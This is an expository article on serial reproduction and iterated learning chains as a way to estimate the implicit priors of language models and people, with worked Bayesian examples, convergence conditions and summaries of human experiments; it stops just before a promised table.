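# Serial reproduction chains as a way to measure the implicit priors of language models

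## What a transmission chain is and what it is meant to reveal

In a transmission chain, one participant's output becomes the next participant's input, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have run these chains with people since at least 1932, first to study memory and later to measure what people expect before they see any evidence. Since 2022, researchers have also run them with language models.

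One such chain concerns how long men live. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked "what age would you predict he might reach?" If the man is 40 and GPT-4 predicts 78, a program draws a new age at random between 1 and 78, say 23, and asks the same question about a man of that age. Each prediction sets the upper limit for the next draw, and the chain runs for twelve rounds. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 of these chains from random starting points.

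Zhu and Griffiths wanted to estimate the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to different lifespans before a prompt supplies the man's age, rather than get a forecast for any one man. After a dozen rounds the starting age should no longer matter, and the 100 final answers together should show these probabilities. They call this distribution the model's implicit prior because the researcher infers it from behaviour and the model need never state it. Asking GPT-4 directly often fails. When they asked it about speculative events, such as the arrival of superhuman AI or a colony on Mars, most replies began with an apology for being unable to give a precise prediction, and the informative ones tended to give ranges as broad as 2040 to 2100.

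### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes how a learner should revise its expectations in the light of evidence. A hypothesis is a possible answer that the learner considers, here a lifespan. The prior is the set of probabilities that the learner gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data at hand. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the data, and Bayes' rule shows how to find it: multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of all these products so that the results add up to one. With *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for the data,

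P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h′* that the learner considers.

A hypothetical learner considers only three lifespans, 60, 80 and 100 years, and gives them prior probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent. The learner then meets a man of 50. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006), which put the lifespan question to undergraduates, assumed that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. On that assumption, the likelihood that the man is 50 at the meeting is 1 in 60 if he will live to 60, 1 in 80 if he will live to 80, and 1 in 100 if he will live to 100. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0050, 0.0075 and 0.0010, and dividing each product by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 37, 56 and 7 per cent.

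### Why one answer hides the prior and a chain brings it out

If the man is 90 instead, the first two lifespans are impossible, so the learner must answer 100, as must any other learner who gives that lifespan a nonzero probability. Someone who thinks centenarians are common and someone who thinks they are very rare will give the same answer, so a researcher who sees only that answer cannot tell which belief the learner holds.

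A question reveals more about the prior when its data are weaker. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used actuarial figures, in which lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, to work out the best guess of total lifespan for men of different ages. For a man of 18, 39 or 51, the guess stays at about 75, so it mostly reflects the prior. For a man of 96, it is only a little above 96. But even a revealing question yields one number, which many different priors could have produced. The undergraduates in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study each gave one guess per topic, and the typical guesses matched what Bayes' rule predicts from the true distributions. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, point out that the prior in people's heads had still not been observed. Critics had already reproduced the same averages with a model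 in which each person remembers only about two relevant cases.

The problem gets worse as the learner gets more evidence. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, give a formula for a learner who hears an object named *N* times, *x* of them with the first of two competing words, and estimates how often speakers use that word. The learner's average estimate is (*x* + α/2) / (*N* + α), where α describes the prior. A learner with a small α expects speakers to use one word almost all the time, while a learner with a large α expects them to use both about equally. If the learner hears 100 namings, 70 of them with the first word, the estimate is 70.0 per cent with α at 0.2 and 68.2 per cent with α at 10, a difference of less than two percentage points. After only 10 namings, 7 with the first word, the estimates would be 69.6 and 60 per cent.

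A chain gets round this by making the learner answer repeatedly from data that earlier answers produced. In the example with three lifespans, the chain starts with the man of 90, which is called its seed. The learner's first answer is 100. The next age can be anything from 1 to 100, and 60 per cent of the time it is 60 or less, which leaves all three lifespans possible. The example assumes that the learner picks each answer at random in proportion to its posterior, so a lifespan with a posterior of 56 per cent comes up 56 per cent of the time. Over many such chains, the answers are spread as follows.

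| | 60 years | 80 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second answer | 22.2% | 51.0% | 26.8% |
| Third answer | 28.3% | 58.5% | 13.2% |
| Fourth answer | 29.7% | 59.7% | 10.6% |
| The learner's prior | 30% | 60% | 10% |

By the fourth round the misleading seed has almost no effect. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) explains that the seed's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every answer. The paper also proves that the match with the prior does not depend on the numbers chosen here. Under stated conditions, the chain reaches and then keeps the same spread of answers whatever its seed, and this spread, called the stationary distribution, is the prior itself. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that this may be surprising, since the party game would lead one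 to expect entirely unpredictable results.

Reali and Griffiths found in an experiment that a chain can reveal a preference that is not visible in a single generation's responses. Participants learned words for objects, and the responses of a single generation showed no preference for letting one word replace the others. After a few generations, each learning from the previous one's output, the preference was very clear.

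### Serial reproduction and iterated learning

Transmission chains come in two designs with separate histories. The older is serial reproduction, in which each participant reproduces or retells the item itself. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described such experiments in *Remembering* (1932). A participant studied a story, a joke or a picture and then reconstructed it from memory, and the next participant studied the reconstruction. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) recounts two of the results. When English speakers passed along "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, many supernatural details disappeared or were replaced by things familiar in English culture. In a drawing chain that began with an Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl, the owl became a cat. *Uncovering visual priors in spatial memory using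 serial reproduction* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2017) reports that this change took ten redrawings.

Bartlett concluded that people's cultural expectations influence what they reconstruct, and that passing the material on exaggerates the effect. His examples are weak evidence for a claim about priors. Xu and Griffiths observe that stories and drawings are hard to control. Without an independent measure of what the participants expected, nobody could check whether the material had moved towards it. A chain that turns a hieroglyphic owl into a cat suggests that English participants found cats easier to remember or draw, but it does not measure how much easier.

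The other design, iterated learning, came out of research on the origins of language. Each participant infers a hypothesis from data, then uses it to generate new data for the next participant. In the late 1990s the linguist Simon Kirby and others built computer simulations in which artificial agents learned to pair signals with meanings by observing a sample of another agent's signals, then produced signals for the next agent to learn from. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the common finding. The first agents learned random pairings, in which the parts of a signal had no relation to the parts of its meaning. As the language passed from agent to agent, it became compositional, meaning that the meaning of a whole expression came to depend on the meanings of its parts. Compositionality lets a reader understand "cyan pentagon" without having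 seen the phrase before.

Kirby's explanation rests on what he calls the bottleneck, the fact that no learner hears the whole language. A random pairing survives only if the next learner happens to observe it, whereas a learner who has grasped a regular pattern can rebuild the parts they missed. Regular patterns therefore survive more often, and up to a point the simulated languages became compositional faster when the agents saw less. Kirby wanted to know whether cultural transmission could account for the structure of language without a long history of natural selection for it. A sceptic could reply that the programmers had built a preference for structure into their learning algorithms, and it was hard to tell what each of the many algorithms had built in. Griffiths and Kalish addressed this by giving the simulated learners an explicit prior. Their proof also suggested a way to measure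 an unknown prior, because if the end of a chain reflects the learners' prior, an experimenter can run a chain to find out what it is.

The lifespan chain is iterated learning. GPT-4 supplies a hypothesis, the lifespan, and a program generates the next datum, the age. A chain in which one model after another retells a news story is serial reproduction, because nobody asks the models for a hypothesis. Researchers do not always keep the names apart, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces iterated learning back to Bartlett, but the distinction affects how to interpret the results. Xu and Griffiths treated remembering as an inference from a noisy impression to the thing that caused it. They showed that serial reproduction then converges on the distribution of items that the prior predicts once the noise of perception and reproduction is included. In their basic model for a simple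 quantity such as the width of a drawn fish, the reproduced widths centre on the width that people expect but vary more than the prior does, so an experimenter who took the final drawings for the prior would get the average right but overstate the spread.

With retold texts, it is also often unclear what the hypotheses would be. Many studies therefore track a measurable property of the text, such as its length or how positive it sounds, and look for an attractor, a value towards which the property moves under repeated rewriting. Researchers can identify an attractor without assuming that the model has a prior. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists the drift of text towards attractors, the evolution of cooperation and the transmission of invented languages among the subjects that researchers have studied with chains of language models.

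### Two meanings of "bias"

In work on transmission chains, a bias is any systematic tendency to favour some answers over others, whether or not it is harmful. In everyday speech and much writing about AI, the word has a narrower meaning, an unfair or harmful prejudice. Expecting an 18-year-old man to live to about 75 is a useful bias in the wider sense. Griffiths and Kalish note that every learning algorithm has some such bias and needs it to succeed, because data alone never determine the answer. Xu and Griffiths similarly note that leaning towards what is usual distorts individual memories but makes memory more accurate overall.

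If a chain about surgeons ends with a low share of women, it has revealed a bias in the wide sense. We need other evidence, starting with the actual share of women among surgeons, to decide whether the figure is also wrong or would lead to unfair treatment.

### How a language model takes part in a chain

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same prompt about a man of 40 can therefore produce the answer 76 on one run and 80 on the next.

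A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most probable answer even more likely. If three one-word answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word. In the chain with three lifespans, a learner who always gave the most probable answer would keep saying 80 after saying it once, because no age up to 80 makes another lifespan more probable. The chain would then reveal nothing about the other 40 per cent of the prior. Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1 because their method requires answers drawn in proportion to the posterior.

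Language models can also pick up a pattern from the prompt, such as from a few solved examples or a record of coin flips, while their weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and a chain of such prompts is iterated in-context learning. Its advantage over a chain of people is that a model with fixed weights and an unchanged question is the same learner in every round. The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior, which is doubtful for a group of volunteers. It is far less certain that the model combines the prompt with its prior as Bayes' rule prescribes, and Zhu and Griffiths name this as the key assumption of their method.

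Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Further training produces a post-trained model, which follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. GPT-4's apologies about the future are typical of a post-trained model. Griffiths and Kalish caution that a prior need not be innate, because it includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for the learner to adopt. For a chatbot, that includes its initial training text, the later training and the wording of the question. A chain run through a post-trained model alone therefore cannot show which of these produced the expectations it measures.

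## Why a chain settles on the prior, and when it does not

Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, first proved that a chain of learners settles on the learners' prior. Their longer 2007 paper gives the full proof and its conditions. A smaller example than the one with three lifespans is enough to follow the proof and see why the conditions matter.

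A learner wants to know whether coffee drinking is common or rare in a town, and considers only two hypotheses. If it is common, 70 per cent of residents drink coffee. If it is rare, 30 per cent do. The learner's prior probability is 0.8 for "common" and 0.2 for "rare". In each round the learner reads the data, which are one resident's yes-or-no answer to "Do you drink coffee?", and picks a hypothesis. A program then generates a new resident's answer as if that hypothesis were true.

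### What happens in one round

After a yes, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "common" and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "rare", so "common" has a posterior probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.903. After a no, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, and the posterior probability of "common" is 0.632. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose that 1,000 such chains run in parallel and that their current answers match the prior, with 800 "common" and 200 "rare". On average, the program produces a yes in 620 chains, 560 of them from "common" and 60 from "rare". The other 380 chains get a no, 240 of them from "common" and 140 from "rare". The next learners see only the yes or the no. Of the 620 who read a yes, 90.3 per cent, or 560, answer "common". Of the 380 who read a no, 63.2 per cent, or 240, answer "common", so the totals are again 800 "common"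 and 200 "rare".

The numbers return because Bayes' rule runs the generating step backwards. Among the chains that show a yes, 560 in 620 got it from "common", and the learner's posterior after a yes is the same fraction. Griffiths and Kalish write this out for any set of hypotheses. If the current hypotheses *h* follow the prior, the probability that the next learner picks some hypothesis *h′* is

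Σ_d P(*h′* | *d*) [ Σ_h P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) ] = Σ_d P(*h′* | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ_d P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*) = P(*h′*).

The sum in square brackets is the overall probability of the data, P(*d*). Bayes' rule turns P(*h′* | *d*) P(*d*) into P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*). Summing this over all possible data leaves only the prior, P(*h′*), because the probabilities of the data under *h′* add up to one. The argument works for any number of hypotheses and any amount of data per round.

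Statisticians already used this procedure, which they call Gibbs sampling. When the joint distribution of two quantities is too complicated to draw from directly, a Gibbs sampler redraws each quantity in turn from its distribution given the current value of the other. After many turns, the pairs follow the joint distribution. In iterated learning, the two quantities are the data and the hypothesis. The program draws *d* from P(*d* | *h*), the learner draws *h* from P(*h* | *d*), and the pairs eventually follow P(*d*, *h*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*). The hypotheses alone then follow the prior, P(*h*). Theorems about Gibbs samplers therefore also apply to chains of learners, including the result that the distance from the final distribution shrinks geometrically.

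The algebra shows only that a chain stays at the prior once it is there. The probabilities of moving between hypotheses show why it gets there from other starting points. If the previous learner answered "common", the next one reads a yes with probability 0.7 and a no with probability 0.3, and so answers "common" with probability 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822. If the previous learner answered "rare", the probability is 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713. If *p* is the probability of "common" in one round, the probability in the next is 0.713 + 0.109*p*. Only *p* = 0.80 stays the same from one round to the next, and each round cuts the distance from 0.80 to about 11 per cent of its previous value. A chain whose seed is a no gives "common" with probability 0.632 in the first answer, 0.782 in the second and 0.798 in the third.

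### The conditions of the proof

The result holds when the following are true.

- Every learner considers the same hypotheses and has the same prior.
- Every learner has the same likelihood, and it is correct: new data really do come from the distribution P(*d* | *h*) that the learner uses to interpret them.
- The learner draws its answer from the posterior.
- Each learner sees the data generated from the previous answer and nothing else.
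- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of rounds, and does not run in a fixed cycle.

Learners can also settle on the prior without forming a single chain. Griffiths and Kalish consider a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, and the share of the population that holds a hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability.

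Breaking a condition in the coffee example changes where the chain settles. The table shows how often the learners answer "common" in the long run when each learner hears from one resident and when each hears from ten.

| What changes | One resident per round | Ten residents per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all conditions hold | 80% | 80% |
| The learner squares and rescales its posterior before drawing | 91% | 84% |
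| The learner always picks the likelier hypothesis | 100% | 76% |
| The program generates a yes with probability 0.9 for "common" and 0.5 for "rare", while the learner still assumes 0.7 and 0.3 | 86% | 99.7% |
| Half of the learners always answer "rare", so that the average prior for "common" is 40% | 38% | 19% |

### Learners who favour the likelier answer

Sampling a language model's one-word answers at a temperature of 0.5 squares the posterior probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. After a yes, the probability of answering "common" rises from 0.903 to 0.989, and after a no from 0.632 to 0.746. The chain then settles at 0.907. An experimenter who knew about the squaring could not recover the prior by reversing it at the end, because squaring and rescaling the prior gives 0.94 rather than 0.907. Taking square roots of 0.907 and 0.093 and rescaling gives 0.76 instead of the true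 prior of 0.80.

A learner who always picks the likelier hypothesis answers "common" after either a yes or a no, since both posteriors are above one half. The chain therefore reaches 100 per cent in one round and stays there. With ten residents per round, the same learner answers "common" whenever at least five say yes, and the chain settles at 76 per cent, slightly below the prior. The learner would follow the same rule with any prior for "common" from just over 50 per cent to about 84 per cent, so all of these priors lead to 76 per cent. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in their example with two languages, where, over a wide range of priors, the result depended only on the overlap between the languages and the rate of speakers' errors.

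The difference between drawing from the posterior and maximising it resolved a puzzle about Kirby's bottleneck. In the early simulations, structure emerged when learners heard little of the language, yet the theorem implies that the amount of data makes no difference in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish confirmed this in simulations with 260 possible languages. When learners drew from the posterior, compositional languages were common if the prior favoured them and scarce if it did not, however many examples each learner heard.

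Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006), in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed that the bottleneck does matter when learners maximise. In their model a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to classes that form the past tense differently. The prior favours regularity only slightly. A fully regular language, with all four meanings in one class, is 1.7 times as probable as one that puts every meaning in a different class. The four fully regular languages together have a prior probability of 2.3 per cent. When learners maximise, the long-run share of these languages is 58 per cent if each learner hears ten examples, 70 per cent with six and 84 per cent with three. Dowman and colleagues note that the strength of the prior often has no effect on these figures, which depend mostly on the order in which the prior ranks the languages.

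Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded that if weak and strong innate preferences produce the same languages, natural selection cannot act on the strength of the preference, and the genes behind it can drift. The same effect makes a prior harder to measure. A chain of maximising learners can show which hypothesis they prefer, but even a very weak preference can produce a nearly unanimous result.

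Griffiths and Kalish gave some reasons to think that people draw from the posterior. In many experiments people match probabilities, choosing an option about as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the best one. On the other hand, maximising gives a learner the best chance of arriving at the language the previous speaker used, and many of the learning algorithms in earlier simulations amount to it. Dowman and colleagues also used maximising to reproduce a feature of real languages. Meanings that came up more often were more often irregular, just as the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses. We can't tell from these arguments how people answer in a particular experiment, so an experimenter has to check before treating the end of a chain as a prior.

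### Data that the learner misreads

The program in the coffee example might draw answers from a different distribution than the learner assumes. Suppose residents say yes too readily, with probability 0.9 where the habit is common and 0.5 where it is rare, and the learner does not know this. The learner's posteriors after a yes and a no are still 0.903 and 0.632, but yes answers are more frequent. The learner now answers "common" with probability 0.876 after a round of "common" and 0.767 after a round of "rare", and the chain settles at 0.861. If residents said no too readily instead, with yes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the chain would settle at 0.739.

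More data make this error worse. When ten residents from a "rare" town answer, about five say yes. The learner considers five yeses equally likely under both hypotheses, so it relies on its prior and usually answers "common". Ten residents from a "common" town produce about nine yeses, which the learner takes as near-certain proof of "common". The chain therefore moves easily from "rare" to "common" but almost never back.

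Such a chain shows no sign of the error as it runs. With one resident per round, it approaches 0.861 from any seed just as fast as the correct chain approaches 0.80. Agreement between chains with different seeds shows that they have settled, but not necessarily on the prior. Changing the amount of data per round is a better check, because the chain should still settle in the same place if all the conditions hold. In the table, the results for one resident and ten differ in every row but the first.

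*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the learners expect errors that do not occur. Twelve jurors take a straw poll by passing round a notepad, and each can read the imprint of the previous juror's vote. Each juror starts with a 60 per cent probability that the evidence favours the plaintiff, treats the previous vote as 90 per cent reliable evidence about the case, and votes in proportion to the resulting posterior. By the twelfth juror, the probability of a vote for the plaintiff is about 67 per cent, and adding more jurors does not change it. Navarro and colleagues explain this as double counting. All the jurors heard the same trial, so the previous juror's vote gives them no new evidence.

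A chain can miss the prior because its data are less noisy than the learners assume. Under the jurors' likelihood, one vote in ten fails to match the hypothesis behind it, but every vote on the pad matches the hypothesis its author picked. If someone secretly reversed one vote in ten before passing on the pad, the jurors' assumption would be true and, by the theorem, the chain would settle at 60 per cent.

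Information from outside the chain also changes the result. Navarro and colleagues cite earlier work by Perfors and Navarro on languages whose speakers talk about things in the world, where the chain settles close to the posterior given what the world contains, not on the prior. In the coffee example, suppose that every learner also reads the same extra "no" in every round, from a resident outside the chain. The learner then behaves exactly like one with a prior of 0.632 for "common", and the chain settles at 0.632. In a chain of prompts, any evidence in the fixed wording of the question has the same effect, so the chain measures what the learner expects after reading the question.

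### Learners with different priors

Navarro and colleagues simulated several chains of people with different priors and found that the chains generally do not settle on the average of those priors, because learners with strong expectations influence the others more than the others influence them.

In one simulation, a chain that mixes learners with two different priors settles on answers that match neither prior, nor a mixture of the two. Each learner hears ten sentences of an artificial language, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten sentences for the next learner. Half of the learners start with a weak expectation that about 67 per cent of sentences follow the rule, and the other half with a strong expectation that only 9 per cent do. The average expectation is 38 per cent, but only 27 per cent of sentences in the mixed chain follow the rule. The learners with the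 weak expectation drop from 67 to 36 per cent, while those with the strong one rise only from 9 to 17.5 per cent.

A small minority with a strong bias can pull a chain far from the population's average prior. Navarro and colleagues also simulated a population in which 95 per cent of learners had no preference and 5 per cent strongly favoured the rule. The average prior expectation was about 52 per cent, but learners followed the rule almost 80 per cent of the time. When all learners maximised, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth round.

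The coffee example shows why more data strengthens the effect. Half of the learners are flexible and have the usual prior, and the other half are stubborn and answer "rare" whatever they read. With one resident per round, a flexible learner who follows a stubborn one sees weak evidence that the habit is rare and mostly keeps to the prior. With ten residents, the same learner sees what looks like strong evidence and usually answers "rare" too. The stubborn learners never change their answer in response, so the share of "common" falls to 19 per cent, less than half of the average prior.

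In further simulations, Navarro and colleagues gave every learner a slightly different expectation about a quantity and compared six kinds of population. In five of them, the average answer stayed close to the average prior. It moved away from it only when the most extreme expectations were also the most firmly held and lay mainly on one side. But in all six, the answers varied less than the learners' priors did, so a chain through a mixed group makes its members look more alike than they are.

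### Hypotheses out of reach, and the speed of a chain

A chain cannot measure the prior probability of a hypothesis that it never reaches. If everyone drinks coffee in a "common" town and nobody does in a "rare" one, a learner who reads a yes must answer "common". The program must then generate another yes, so no later learner will ever answer "rare". Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink. If an experimenter starts half of the chains with a yes and half with a no, half of the final answers will be "common" whatever the prior, because each chain's seed determines all of its answers.

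Chains that rarely move between hypotheses have a milder form of the same problem. If 99 per cent of residents drink coffee in a "common" town and 1 per cent do in a "rare" one, the theorem still applies, and the long-run chance of being at "common" is still 80 per cent. But a chain seeded with a no has only a 42 per cent chance of being at "common" in the twelfth round. It takes 71 rounds to come within a percentage point of the prior, compared with three rounds under the original figures of 70 and 30 per cent.

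How fast the chain settles depends on how strongly each answer affects the next. With two hypotheses, the measure of this effect is the difference between the two probabilities of moving into "common", here 0.822 − 0.713 = 0.109. This difference is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, and it equals the fraction of the distance from the final distribution that remains after each round. With ten residents per round it rises to 0.687, so each round removes only 31 per cent of the remaining distance, compared with 89 per cent when the learner hears from one resident. At a value of 1, the influence of the seed never fades.

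Informative data slow a chain down because the next learner can infer the previous learner's hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish found that more examples per learner and fewer transmission errors both slowed the chain, and that with large amounts of data one language would persist through many rounds. Successive answers in a slow chain are nearly copies of one another, so 100 rounds provide much less information about the prior than 100 independent answers would. If learners draw from the posterior, an experimenter can speed up the chain by showing them less data, without changing the chain's final distribution.

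Even a chain with many possible hypotheses can settle on the prior quickly if the prior is strong enough. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) simulated learners who each inferred a straight line from 20 points and then produced 20 points for the next learner. The prior strongly favoured lines with a slope of 1, and the chain started from a line with a slope of −1. Within nine learners, the line had a positive slope.

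### When participants reproduce the item itself

The coffee chain produces a series of yeses and noes as well as a series of hypotheses. The share of yeses settles at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 per cent. This is the probability that the learner, before seeing any evidence, gives to a random resident saying yes. Statisticians call this distribution over answers the prior predictive distribution. It depends on the likelihood as well as the prior. A learner with a prior of only 0.55 for "common" would also produce 62 per cent if it took "common" to mean that 80 per cent of residents drink coffee and "rare" to mean that 40 per cent do.

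In serial reproduction, these items are all that an experimenter sees. In the model of Xu and Griffiths, a participant gets a noisy impression *x* of the width of a drawn fish, infers the true width *μ* by drawing it from the posterior P(*μ* | *x*), and later produces a new width from P(*x* | *μ*). These are again the two steps of a Gibbs sampler. The widths settle on

P(*x*) = ∫ P(*x* | *μ*) P(*μ*) d*μ*,

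which is the average of the noisy widths that each true width would produce, weighted by the prior.

For bell-shaped distributions, three numbers determine the whole course of the chain: the mean of the prior, its variance σ₀² and the variance of the noise σₓ². On average, each reproduction moves from the width just seen toward the mean of the prior, keeping a fraction σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₓ²) of the distance from that mean. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the noise has one of 0.5 centimetres, the fraction is 0.8, so each reproduction closes a fifth of the gap on average. The chain converges faster when participants have noisier perception, because they rely more on expectation, and more slowly when their expectations are vaguer, because they rely more on the drawing.

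Xu and Griffiths also worked out what happens if people store or reproduce widths differently. With the same standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 centimetres, their formulas give the following spreads for the final widths.

| What the participant stores | How the participant reproduces it | Standard deviation of the final widths |
|---|---|---|
| A draw from the posterior | With noise | 1.12 cm |
| A draw from the posterior | Exactly | 0.75 cm |
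| The single best estimate | With noise | 0.83 cm |
| The single best estimate | Exactly | 0 cm |

The widths centre on the mean of the prior in all four cases, but their spread exceeds the prior's 1 centimetre only in the first. A participant who draws a width from the posterior and reproduces that width exactly allows for noise that the previous participant never added, as the jurors did, so the spread comes out too small. Xu and Griffiths dismiss the combination with no variation as unrealistic for people, but they point out that the other three cannot be distinguished using data from a chain. To recover the spread of the prior, an experimenter therefore needs a separate measurement of the participants' noise and of how they answer.

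## Learning and estimation chains with people

The proof applies to learners who follow Bayes' rule, and only experiments can show whether people follow it closely enough for the proof to apply to them. Such an experiment needs evidence of participants' expectations that doesn't come from the chain itself. From 2006 on, psychologists ran chains on curves, categories, everyday quantities, word frequencies, causes and rhythms, and this independent evidence was much better for some topics than for others.

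### Learning a curve

Kalish and colleagues taught 288 undergraduates a relation between two lengths. On each of 50 training trials, a participant saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical bar with a slider, and then saw the correct height. The participant then completed 50 test trials without corrections, half of them with new horizontal bars. These test answers became the next participant's training examples.

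The experiment had 32 chains of nine people. Eight chains started from a rising straight line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs of lengths. In 28 of the 32, the answers ended on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of those chains had started there, so the evidence of change comes from the 24 chains that started elsewhere, 20 of which reached a rising line. Three chains ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth person.

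Earlier experiments on single learners had found that people's first guesses tend to follow a rising line, and that they need the least training to learn one. This supports the direction in which the chains moved but gives no figure to compare with 28 out of 32. Kalish and colleagues took the falling lines as a sign that people give such lines a small prior probability. However, two of the three came from the eight chains that started with a falling line, so the seed may still have had some influence after nine generations. With so few chains, this pattern could also be due to chance. Kalish and colleagues acknowledged that they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had settled and to map the prior in detail.

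### Categories of known difficulty

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used categories that earlier research had ranked by how easily people learn them. The items were eight drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. Each category, or "species", contained four of the eight. There are 70 such categories, and they fall into six types. In Type I, a single feature decides membership, as in "all the black ones". In Type II, two features decide it together, as in "round and black, or square and white". Types III, IV and V follow a one-feature rule with an exception. In Type VI, no two members share more than one feature. The psychologist Roger Shepard and two colleagues had found in 1961 that people learn Type I most easily, then Type II, then Types III to V, and finally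 Type VI.

Each participant completed six chains of ten rounds alone, one seeded with a category of each type. In each round, the screen showed two members of a species next to the 15 categories that contained both, and the participant picked a category. A program then drew two members of that category at random as the examples for the next round. The program also mixed in an equal number of unconnected trials. In a second experiment, participants saw three members, which left five possible categories.

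In both experiments, the choices moved towards Type I whatever the seed. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior by finding the probabilities that best explained people's choices among the candidates on all trials.

| Type of category | Share of the 70 categories | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.6% | 68.7% | 65.1% |
| II | 8.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
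| III | 34.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| IV | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| V | 34.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| VI | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

With these priors, the Bayesian model predicted the share of each type in each round with correlations of 0.997 and 0.992. One type took about two thirds of the choices, so any model that predicted this would have correlated highly. The similarity of the last two columns is better evidence for the model, because the amount of data should affect only the speed of the chain. With two examples, the chains had almost settled after two or three rounds, while with three examples, Type I was still gaining after ten.

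Type VI does not fit the ranking. It is the hardest type to learn, but it contains only two categories, so each has a prior probability of about 2 per cent, almost as much as a Type II category and about six times as much as a Type V category. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants had to memorise the examples, while theirs could see everything at once and may have noticed how symmetrical a Type VI category is. If so, the chain measured what people expect in this task, and a ranking from a different task is only a rough check on it.

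A later review, *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, describes how Griffiths, Christian and Kalish extended the work in 2008 by also running chains that passed from person to person and by giving some participants examples of non-members as well as members. In two later category-learning experiments, other researchers found that chains with one person covered a wider variety of hypotheses than chains with several people.

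Canini (2011), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization*, used chains to compare two theories of how people store a category. In prototype theories, people remember one typical member, and in exemplar theories, they remember every member they have met. A researcher can run chains with people and with a computer model of each theory, then compare where the chains end. *Discovering inductive biases in categorization through iterated learning* (2011) did this with several sets of stimuli, and neither type of model fully matched the people. Canini concluded that people's representations are more flexible than either theory implies. In *Revealing human inductive biases for category learning by simulating cultural transmission*, Canini, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) reported that chains often ended on a straight boundary along a single dimension, such as size, when people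 could pick out such a dimension. Decades of ordinary category-learning experiments had also pointed to a preference for such boundaries.

### Everyday quantities

Statistics on quantities such as lifespans and film running times show what a well-informed person should expect, and Lewandowsky and colleagues used them to test chains against real distributions. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana to make 20 predictions on each of eight topics, including lifespans, film takings, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking time of cakes. Each person had a separate chain for each topic, and the program mixed the topics at random. Each chain started with one of five seeds, such as a man aged 18 or 96, and the program drew the later values from the person's answers, as in the lifespan chain with GPT-4.

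The experiment also tested the rival model with two remembered cases. In this model, proposed by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), a person predicts a man's lifespan by ignoring any remembered age at death below his current age and answering with the lowest that remains. For example, someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 answers 89 when asked about a man of 80. The program then draws an age between 1 and 89. Once it draws 70 or less, the person answers 70, and every later answer is also 70 because no later age can be above 70. In simulations with two remembered cases, between 77 and 100 per cent of chains had reached a constant answer after ten trials, depending on the topic.

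The participants did not do this. In their last ten answers on every topic, they still tended to give higher predictions for higher starting values. For lifespans, the average prediction rose by 0.22 years for each extra year of the man's age, and 26 of the 35 participants gave higher predictions for older men. Lewandowsky and colleagues also compared the spread of these answers across all participants with the spread each theory predicts. The table gives the typical distance between predicted and observed answers in each topic's own units, so a lower figure means a better fit.

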